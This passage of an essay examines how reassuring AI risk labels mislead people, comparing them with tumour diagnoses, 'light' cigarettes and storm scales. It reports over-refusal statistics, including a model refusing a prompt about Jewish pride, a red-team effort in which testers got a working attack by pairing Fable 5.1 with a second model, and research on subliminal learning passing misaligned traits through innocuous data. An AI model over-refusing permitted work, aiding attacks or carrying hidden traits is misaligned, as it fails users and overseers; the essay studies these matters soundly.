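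Other researchers have found little or no effect. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, report that seals generally didn't change trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants understood seals for verification (a formal check of the system) the least and wanted verification the most. One explanation for such conflicting results, described in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), is that labels matter most for systems that seem moderately trustworthy. Who issues the rating may matter even more when a company rates its own product, as OpenAI does.

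The choice of word also has some effect. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word made no significant difference to how they judged particular situations, but those who read "trustworthy" were more likely to see the technology as benevolent. "Trustworthy" normally describes people, and some of that meaning seems to carry over to the car, as the kindly sense of "benign" can carry over to a tumour.

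### What people think a score leaves out

A small user study of the Systemic Risk Index addresses the question more directly. The index is a public website that grades AI models and their developers from F− to A+ on four severe risks, and a higher grade means a safer model. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, asked 21 people to explore the site and then rate their agreement with 13 statements about it.

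| Statement, paraphrased | People who agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| It is clear whether a higher score is better | 20 |
| I can easily find the sources, methods and limitations | 15 |
| The site makes clear that one score can't show an organisation is "safe" | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

Emmerson and colleagues conclude that users generally understood the ratings. The first two rows support that conclusion, but 11 of the 21 didn't agree that they knew what the score leaves out. The researchers recruited people who were easy to reach and asked them to judge their own understanding, so testing that understanding directly might give worse results. The sample is also far too small to estimate how common the problem is.

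The index leaves out much that a reader might want to know. Its tests put each question to a model in several ways. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both average about 72 out of 100, but they score 49 and 36 if only the worst answer to each question counts. Visitors can switch between the two views. The grade for "loss of control" is based on a single set of forced-choice questions about matters such as whether the model wants power. Someone who sees a B+ there could easily assume the testing was much broader.

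Short summaries help people use information about an AI system, but people may still misread its risk level. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave 235 Americans a short card about one supermarket AI system and a full report about another. Both documents listed the system's risks, benefits and risk level under the EU's AI Act. Participants then wrote an email for or against each system. Members of the public wrote better emails with the card (2.92 out of 5, compared with 1.91) and finished about a minute sooner. AI developers and compliance experts also did better with the card.

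The study did not measure what participants thought "high risk" or "limited risk" meant. In a focus group during the card's design, one member of the public wanted it to show "right away how safe the product is" and to name whoever had certified it. Someone who wants that from a card will probably read the risk level as a statement of how safe the product is.

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing cards, including Bogucka's, list possible harms but also give little guidance on how to describe the uncertainty about them. They reviewed 21 measures of fairness in hiring software (22, according to their abstract) and found that only one could express uncertainty as a probability. Of the published results, 75% included no estimate of how much they might vary.

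A common American test treats hiring as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose two programs both average a ratio of 85%, and each program's ratio varies between hiring rounds along a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for the first program and 10 for the second, the ratio would fall below 80% in about 16% of rounds for the first and about 31% for the second. A card that gives only the average would make the two programs look equally fair. Wilson and colleagues propose a report card that includes uncertainty, but they haven't yet tested whether readers understand it.

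### Do warnings help?

If a reassuring label makes people too trusting, a company could add a warning. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested warnings on 500 people, using conversations about health. One group saw only a generic disclaimer, while the others first read a series of cards about the risks of chatbots. The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards specifically about health reduced it further.

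But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence was higher with the cards among participants who knew more about AI, and lower among those less inclined to analytical thinking. A warning may leave a reader vaguely distrustful but still unsure whether to ask a chatbot about her test results.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel of theirs. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and for some of them, it added that this can harm relationships. Both versions lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but neither significantly changed how right people thought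 they were or whether they meant to make up. A banner that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection". Their contrast between what people think of the chatbot and how it affects them is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The longer banner lowered one measure of trust by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by nearly as much, 0.09, though only the first effect was statistically significant. The experiment does show that any benefit was small, since even the most favourable figure consistent with the data is about 0.2 standard deviations.

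Warnings about particular answers may work better than a banner that never changes, but the evidence so far is modest. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 frequent chatbot users spent two weeks with a browser tool that used a second AI to check each reply for 14 kinds of problem. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour. When the tool finds nothing wrong, it displays a notice that it detected no issues, which is also a low rating. A user could take that notice to cover far more than the 14 kinds of problem the tool checks for.

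### "Light" cigarettes

For decades, American cigarette companies measured tar with a machine that took a two-second, 35 mL puff once a minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length. A pad trapped the particles in the smoke, and tar was the weight of those particles minus water and nicotine. Companies usually sold brands that yielded roughly 7 to 14 mg of tar as "light" and those that yielded less as "ultra light".

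Many light cigarettes had tiny holes around the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The testing machine left these holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers, usually without knowing they were there. Smokers also tend to seek a steady dose of nicotine, so when a cigarette gives them less, they take bigger or more frequent puffs, which researchers call compensation. A tougher Canadian test seals the holes and takes a 55 mL puff every 30 seconds, or 110 mL a minute, more than three times as much as the American test.

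Martin Jarvis and colleagues estimated the effect in 2001 from the saliva of about 2,000 English smokers. The machine drew six and a half times as much nicotine from each cigarette of the strongest brands as from the weakest (0.91 mg compared with 0.14 mg), but smokers absorbed only about 12% more (about 1.31 mg compared with 1.17 mg).

In the same year, Saul Shiffman and colleagues published a telephone survey of more than 2,000 daily smokers in the United States. On average, the smokers believed that light cigarettes reduced the health risks of smoking by about 25% and ultra lights by about a third. In 2004, a study of nearly a million Americans by Jeffrey Harris and colleagues found that smokers of low-tar and very low-tar brands were as likely to die of lung cancer as smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes.

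The European Union banned words such as "light", "mild" and "low tar" from cigarette packets in 2003, and the United States followed in 2010. Companies used colours instead, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. As with tumours, the belief persisted after the misleading word was removed. Surveys by Ron Borland and colleagues found that belief in the benefits of light cigarettes in Britain fell around the time of the ban and then partly recovered.

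The tar figures were correct for the machine, but people didn't smoke the way the machine did. An AI rating can go wrong in the same way if testers ask single questions but users talk to the system for hours. Tests for deliberate misuse are less prone to this error, because good testers try to behave worse than almost any real user. Cigarette companies could also design a product to score well on a known test, as AI developers can when they tune a model to a benchmark. Smokers also had a motive to believe the label, because it let them feel better about a habit they found hard to give up. Some heavy chatbot users may have a similar motive, though no study described here tested that.

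### "Slight" and "moderate" storms

American forecasters use five words for the risk of severe thunderstorms. The table gives the chance of a tornado within 25 miles that normally put a place in each category at the time of the study described below. Forecasters could choose a higher category if they expected unusually strong tornadoes.

| Official order | Word | Colour | Chance of a tornado nearby |
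|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Marginal | Green | 2% |
| 2 | Slight | Yellow | 5% |
| 3 | Enhanced | Orange | 10% |
| 4 | Moderate | Red | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | High | Magenta | 45% |

Sean Ernst and colleagues tested the scale in *Colorful Language* (2021), using a survey designed to represent adults in the 48 contiguous states. Participants ranked the five words, and separately the five colours, from least to greatest risk. They ordered the colours much as forecasters do, but they tended to put "slight" below "marginal" and "moderate" below "enhanced", the reverse of the official order in both cases. People who were better with numbers made fewer mistakes with both words and colours.

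Confusing "slight" with "marginal" probably does little harm, but misreading "moderate" is more worrying. In everyday English it means middling, so a family may relax on hearing that the risk has gone from "enhanced" to "moderate", even though the chance of a tornado nearby has tripled. The words were harder to interpret in the ranking task than in a real forecast, which also shows the colour on a map and often gives the level as a number out of five. The task also didn't measure whether people took shelter.

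Even people who know the order of risk levels can misjudge the distance between them. In a survey with 3,195 responses, Abby Morgan and colleagues (2023) asked skiers and other backcountry users about North America's five avalanche danger levels. Respondents most commonly thought that danger rises in equal steps, whereas avalanche scientists think each step is larger than the last. Readers face the same difficulty with Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, because the words don't show whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

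### Words, numbers and verdicts

Giving readers numbers can correct some of these misreadings. In 2004, Peter Knapp and colleagues asked 120 patients who took statins to estimate their chance of a side effect. Some had read the word European guidelines recommend, and the others had read the percentage.

| Side effect | Word | Percentage | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the percentage |
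|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | Common | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | Rare | 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

Patients overestimated both risks even when given the number, but they overestimated them by much more when given words. Those told that a risk was "rare" thought it affected nearly one person in five.

If people read "low" as they read "rare", they may think the risk is greater than the company means, which is the opposite of false reassurance. But they can still be falsely reassured about harms the rating doesn't cover. A mother might overestimate the chance that a chatbot will help a terrorist and still wrongly take "low risk" to mean that it is safe for her son.

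Using a word and a number together is a reasonable compromise. David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries interpret terms used by the UN's climate panel, such as "very unlikely". Readers' estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the word in each sentence. A definition in a separate table helped less, probably because readers have to remember to look it up. AI companies usually define their levels in a separate document.

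A verdict can also change how people understand a number they already have. In 2007, Brian Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues asked women to imagine the result of a prenatal screening test. All of them read a numerical risk, and some also read that the result was "positive" or "abnormal". Those women thought the risk was greater, worried more and were keener on amniocentesis, an invasive follow-up test, than women who saw the same number alone. "Negative" or "normal" had the opposite effect. The verdict added information about which side of a cut-off the result fell on, but it didn't change the chance that anything was wrong.

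A sentence about the remaining risk can limit this effect. Theresa Marteau and colleagues (2001) asked British women what a "normal" smear test result meant. When the result came with a short explanation, more of them understood that some risk of cervical cancer remained. A phrase such as "does not reach our High threshold" needs such an explanation more than "low risk" does, because "low risk" already implies that some risk remains.

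Companies may hesitate to publish uncertain numbers for fear of looking incompetent. In five experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

### Rewriting "low risk"

Suppose a company labels its chatbot "low risk" after testing whether it gives dangerous advice about medicines. Pharmacists wrote 6,000 questions, and 6 of the answers were dangerous. That is 10 in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 22. The figures are invented.

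| What the reader needs | Rewritten label |
|---|---|
| The harm | Advice that could lead someone to take a dangerous dose of medicine |
| The users | Adults asking in English |
| The test conditions | 6,000 single questions written by pharmacists, with the usual safety filters on |
| The number and its uncertainty | About 10 dangerous answers in every 10,000; the true rate for questions like these is probably between 4 and 22 |
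| What was not tested | Children, other languages, long conversations, people trying to get round the filters, and all other harms, including emotional dependence |
| The date | Tested in November 2026; the result may not apply after a change to the model or its filters |

The rewritten label uses the same denominator for every rate, because readers can compare 4, 10 and 22 in 10,000 more easily than one in 2,500, one in 1,000 and one in 450. Bogucka and colleagues cite evidence that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". The confidence interval doesn't account for differences between test questions and real ones, so the rate in ordinary use could be outside it. A company could follow Wilson and colleagues by stating whether the evidence behind the estimate is strong, moderate or weak.

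The new label doesn't include the word "low". Whether 10 dangerous answers in 10,000 is low depends on the alternative. That rate may be worse than a pharmacist's and better than a neighbour's, and telling readers so would help them more than the word "low". If the company wants to keep the word, it should put it next to the number and say who set the cut-off.

The main drawback of the new label is its length. It has about 90 words, while the original has two, and many people won't read them. In one experiment, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly everyone missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study in which people found long descriptions of AI models harder to understand than short ones. Detail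 can also reassure people who don't take it in, as the seal with seven criteria may have done.

A company could therefore put one sentence where people will see it and link it to the full table:

"In short tests with adults, about 10 in 10,000 answers gave dangerous medicine advice; not tested with children or in long conversations."

This sentence leaves out the range, the date and most of the conditions, but it keeps the harm, the number and two of the most important gaps. Before release, the company could show it to a few hundred parents and ask them whether the chatbot has been shown to be safe for a 13-year-old. If many say yes, the sentence should be revised.

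## Where does the comparison between tumours and AI fail?

A benign tumour can blind someone, and a chatbot with accurate low risk ratings can encourage a delusion. In both cases the label is correct but doesn't cover the harm. Tumours and AI are alike in this respect, but much of the rest of the comparison fails.

| Point of comparison | Tumour | AI system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm outside the label | From size, position, hormones or treatment | From whatever the rating doesn't cover | Holds |
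| Limits of a clean result | The sample may miss the worst part | The tests may miss the worst behaviour | Holds |
| Criterion | Invasion and spread | Harms and cut-offs that people choose | Fails |
| What the label names | A kind of growth | An amount of risk, or a level of ability | Holds partly |
| Track record | Decades of outcomes | Weeks or months | Fails |
| Stability | One growth in one patient | Varies with users, tools, safeguards and updates | Fails |
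| Deliberate misuse | None | Some users attempt it | Fails |
| Who gives the label | A pathologist | Often the company selling the system | Holds partly, if outsiders review it |
| Scale | Mass effect | Exposure | Holds partly |

### The missing criterion

When a pathologist calls a tumour benign, a colleague can check the same slide for invasion. The two may disagree. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, counts unstable expert labels among the obstacles to judging software that classifies bone marrow cells. Pathologists also dispute what brain invasion means in a meningioma, but they are arguing about something in the tissue.

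The harms AI might cause, such as a hacked power grid, a wrong tax deadline or a teenager's dependence on a chatbot, have no such property in common. Somebody has to choose which harms to rate and how much of each is too much. Testers can't find the line between "low" and "high" risk just by studying the model.

OpenAI's label "below Critical" resembles "benign" more than "low risk" does, because a capability threshold is closer to a biological criterion. Testers can check whether a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems. But OpenAI chose that ability as its threshold, and a company can change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) both assesses the company's models and announces updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. The WHO also reclassifies tumours, as it did with pituitary tumours, but doctors can compare the new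 class with what happens to patients over the following decades.

Other industries have set limits without a biological criterion. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West describe how the American engineer Chauncey Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks people already accept in daily life. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military AI, argue that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it.

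Starr's limit wouldn't transfer easily to a chatbot. For one with 1.2 billion users, the limit would allow 120,000 deaths a year. A society might accept that death rate from a power station with a few thousand people living nearby but reject it from a product with so many users, so society probably needs to decide separately for each technology.

### A kind and an amount

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a condition that can cause harm, from the risk it poses. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably. A benign diagnosis means one hazard, cancer, is absent, whereas a low-risk rating often means the hazard is there but the developer doesn't expect it to do much damage.

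People therefore misread the two labels in different ways. "Benign" describes a kind of growth, but a patient may take it to mean that the growth will do little harm. She needs to know how big her tumour is and what it is pressing on. A mother who sees "low risk" on a chatbot is told how much risk there is, but she mistakenly applies that rating to harms that nobody measured. She needs to know which harms the rating covers.

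A risk rating can also rise because of uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the change from "very low" to "low" in August reflected greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The word "low" doesn't show how much of the rating reflects danger and how much reflects uncertainty, whereas a pathologist who is unsure how a tumour will behave can use the borderline code, /1.

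### Too new for a track record

Anthropic published that system card on 1 September 2026. Ten weeks later it announced the next version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A registry needs at least five years to measure five-year survival, and by then most of today's models will probably be out of use.

Earlier models provide some evidence about new ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 publicly downloadable models and found that those from the same family tended to behave alike. Between Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless requests refused in one test rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and unsafe answers to harmful requests stayed below 0.12%. The researchers had few generations to compare and couldn't tell whether the pattern would last.

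Anthropic's August report also relies partly on experience with the company's earlier models, but it lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Pathologists have less reason to worry that the behaviour of meningiomas will change from one year to the next.

### One model, several levels of risk

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with the same numbers learned in training. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

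Even without those extra safeguards, the model's behaviour depends on its standing instructions. Anthropic sent it harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages. It gave some harmful help in 5.3% of cases with no standing instructions, and in 0.5% with the instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer site. Of the four models that Anthropic tested both ways, Fable 5.1 did worst without instructions and nearly matched the best with them. Anthropic's count of harmful answers included many that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail, so 5.3% may overstate the danger. The elevenfold difference still shows that a rating for the model alone would mislead anyone using it in a different setting.

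Performance can also change when nobody modifies the system. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, give the example of a program that has learned to recognise Covid from its early symptoms. As the virus mutates and the symptoms change, the program makes more mistakes.

Tumours and chatbots both change, and some benign tumours become malignant. But a change in one woman's meningioma affects only her, while an update to a chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people within days.

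### Misuse and self-assessment

A tumour may stop responding to a drug without anyone helping it, whereas an AI developer has to consider people who deliberately look for gaps in the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get hacking help from Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. According to Anthropic, the testers never got a complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by also using a second, less capable AI model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable, so Fable may have added little. But a rating for one model can't fully describe what a person can do with several.

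Unlike a pathologist, Anthropic also sells what it assesses. It ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, although outside testers contributed. Mowshowitz calls borderline ratings like these "a function of vibes", meaning that the company collects a lot of data and then goes by feel, but he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

A patient who doubts her diagnosis can send the slide to another hospital, but an outsider who doubts an AI developer's risk rating usually needs the developer's permission to see the evidence. Developers sometimes publish unwelcome results about themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating and disclosed an apparently more powerful internal model that it didn't plan to release.

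### Is exposure like mass effect?

A large tumour and a widely used chatbot can both do a lot of harm because of their scale, even when each cell or answer looks unremarkable, but the harm grows differently. As a tumour in the skull grows, the pressure hardly rises at first, then rises steeply as the room runs out. A chatbot's users don't share a closed space, so one person's risk doesn't normally rise when another million people sign up, and the expected number of injuries grows in proportion to the number of users.

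The curve for a single disaster bends the opposite way from the pressure curve. Suppose each person who tries to use a system for a terrible attack has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding.

| People who try | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

When the pressure in a skull is very high, removing a few millilitres can lower it a lot. But cutting the number of would-be attackers from 10,000 to 9,000 would barely change the chance of at least one success, though it would reduce the expected number of attacks by a tenth. Someone reasoning from the tumour might therefore wrongly expect small cuts in AI use to help most when use is highest.

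A tumour also has no benefit for its host, so a surgeon who can remove it safely has little reason to leave it in. But a chatbot has benefits, and they grow with its use. A common medicine with a rare side effect is a better comparison for exposure than a tumour.

### "Benign" requests

AI researchers also use the word "benign", usually in its everyday sense of "harmless". A benign prompt is a request that a model ought to answer, and a model that refuses one is over-refusing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a programmer's question about stopping a program, not a question about killing a snake.

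Al Hasan and Biswas measured both over-refusal and unsafe answers to harmful requests. The table gives results for five of the 21 models they tested, on one set of test prompts. Another AI model judged the answers.

| Model | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
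| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

A model that often refuses harmless requests isn't necessarily safe. Airavata refused two in five of them and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful requests. Across all 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones unsafely was close to zero (−0.03). But 21 models are too few to support Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about how it handles harmful requests, since a correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41 would fit the data. Their two AI judges also agreed much better about refusals than about which answers were unsafe.

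Over-refusal can be insulting as well as inconvenient. Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a prompt expressing the writer's love for their Jewish heritage and pride in being Jewish, in case its answer seemed discriminatory. It apparently reacted to the subject without taking account of what the prompt said about it.

These are fairly small models, and some newer ones do much better on their developers' own tests. Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's benign requests when it had no standing instructions and 0.34% when it did. The problem persists with spoken requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that the audio model Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The two tests used different requests, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

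Anthropic's "0%" figure also excludes the effect of the separate filters in the finished product, because the company tested the model without them. It acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters still block some benign work, so the figure does not guarantee that Fable 5.1 will never turn a programmer away.

### Data that looks harmless

Training data that looks benign can change a model in a way that nobody reading the data would expect. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for cats and have it produce lists of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student may then be more likely than before to name a cat when asked for its favourite animal.

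*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves computation by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect appeared with some LoRA settings but disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one experiment, the share of a student model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% originally to as much as 50.4% when the instructions matched those used in training. Without any instructions, it never rose above about 13%.

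That makes subliminal learning less alarming, but it doesn't show how far the effect extends. Nief and colleagues worked with small models that anyone can download. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation on those models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

Other researchers have found the effect in more settings. The student may pick up a trait related to the teacher's, such as a liking for a different colour, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through the scores that one model gives another's answers, though a trait that passed to one student did not pass to another. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the work beyond language models and points out that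 earlier experiments couldn't show whether a student had acquired the teacher's preference for owls or had only become more likely to mention them.

Most of these experiments involve favourite animals and colours, but researchers have also reported that misaligned behaviour can transfer. Checking what data is about may therefore not be enough to call it benign. Pathologists have long experience connecting how cells look with how they later behave, but nobody has comparable experience with lists of numbers.

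The result depends on the student too. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model, though it can sometimes cross between different ones. The same numbers might therefore change one model but not another. In this respect data is a little like a benign tumour, whose danger can depend on where it grows.

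### Do medical analogies do more harm than good?

Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish two uses of analogy in science. In a predictive analogy, researchers infer an unknown property from known similarities, as when the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that Mars might have life because it resembled the Earth. A generative analogy suggests a way of doing research. In the 1950s, for example, the physicist George Gamow treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code to be broken, and biologists began testing possible codes. Ratti and Zuchowski think comparisons between medicine and AI should be generative.

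On that view, surveys of patients can't show that people misread "low risk", but they can suggest how to find out. Researchers could ask people who define a rating correctly which dangers they think it excludes. Medicine also offers a model for the labels. Drug trials establish at what dose, in which patients and under what conditions a drug works. Ratti and Zuchowski propose similar records for AI systems, including their intended users, data and equipment. Such a record would have to distinguish Fable 5.1 with its standing instructions from Fable 5.1 without them.

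*Model Medicine* (2026) takes the comparison much further, proposing a science of diagnosing and treating disorders in AI models, with its own anatomy, physiology and genetics. It argues that the problems have the same structure as medical ones, and denies that this treats models as living things. AI researchers could learn from doctors, who have centuries of practice in classifying faults inside systems they only partly understand.

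One objection to describing AI in medical terms is that the language shapes what people believe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews arguments that common metaphors for AI mislead the public and even scientists. One comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned that a programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may start to feel that it understands. Medical words could mislead in a similar way by making a developer seem like a doctor and a harmful product like a sick patient. OpenAI decided to launch the update that flattered its users, whereas a meningioma grows without anyone deciding that it should.

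These ideas have sources outside medicine too. Khlaaf also recommends defining the conditions in which an AI system is meant to work, an idea she takes from self-driving cars. She argues that without such limits, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk.

The objection is strongest against medical language as a general description of AI and weaker against a comparison between two reassuring labels, which doesn't require anyone to think of a chatbot as ill. Comparing AI to a drug would avoid some of the tumour comparison's faults, since companies make and sell drugs, millions of people take them and some people misuse them. But *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) warns against taking the drug comparison too far, because a drug's chemical composition is usually stable while an AI system may change after approval. The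 word "approval" could also mislead, because someone who hears a chatbot compared to a medicine may assume that an independent regulator has checked it, when the company's own leadership may have made the final decision.
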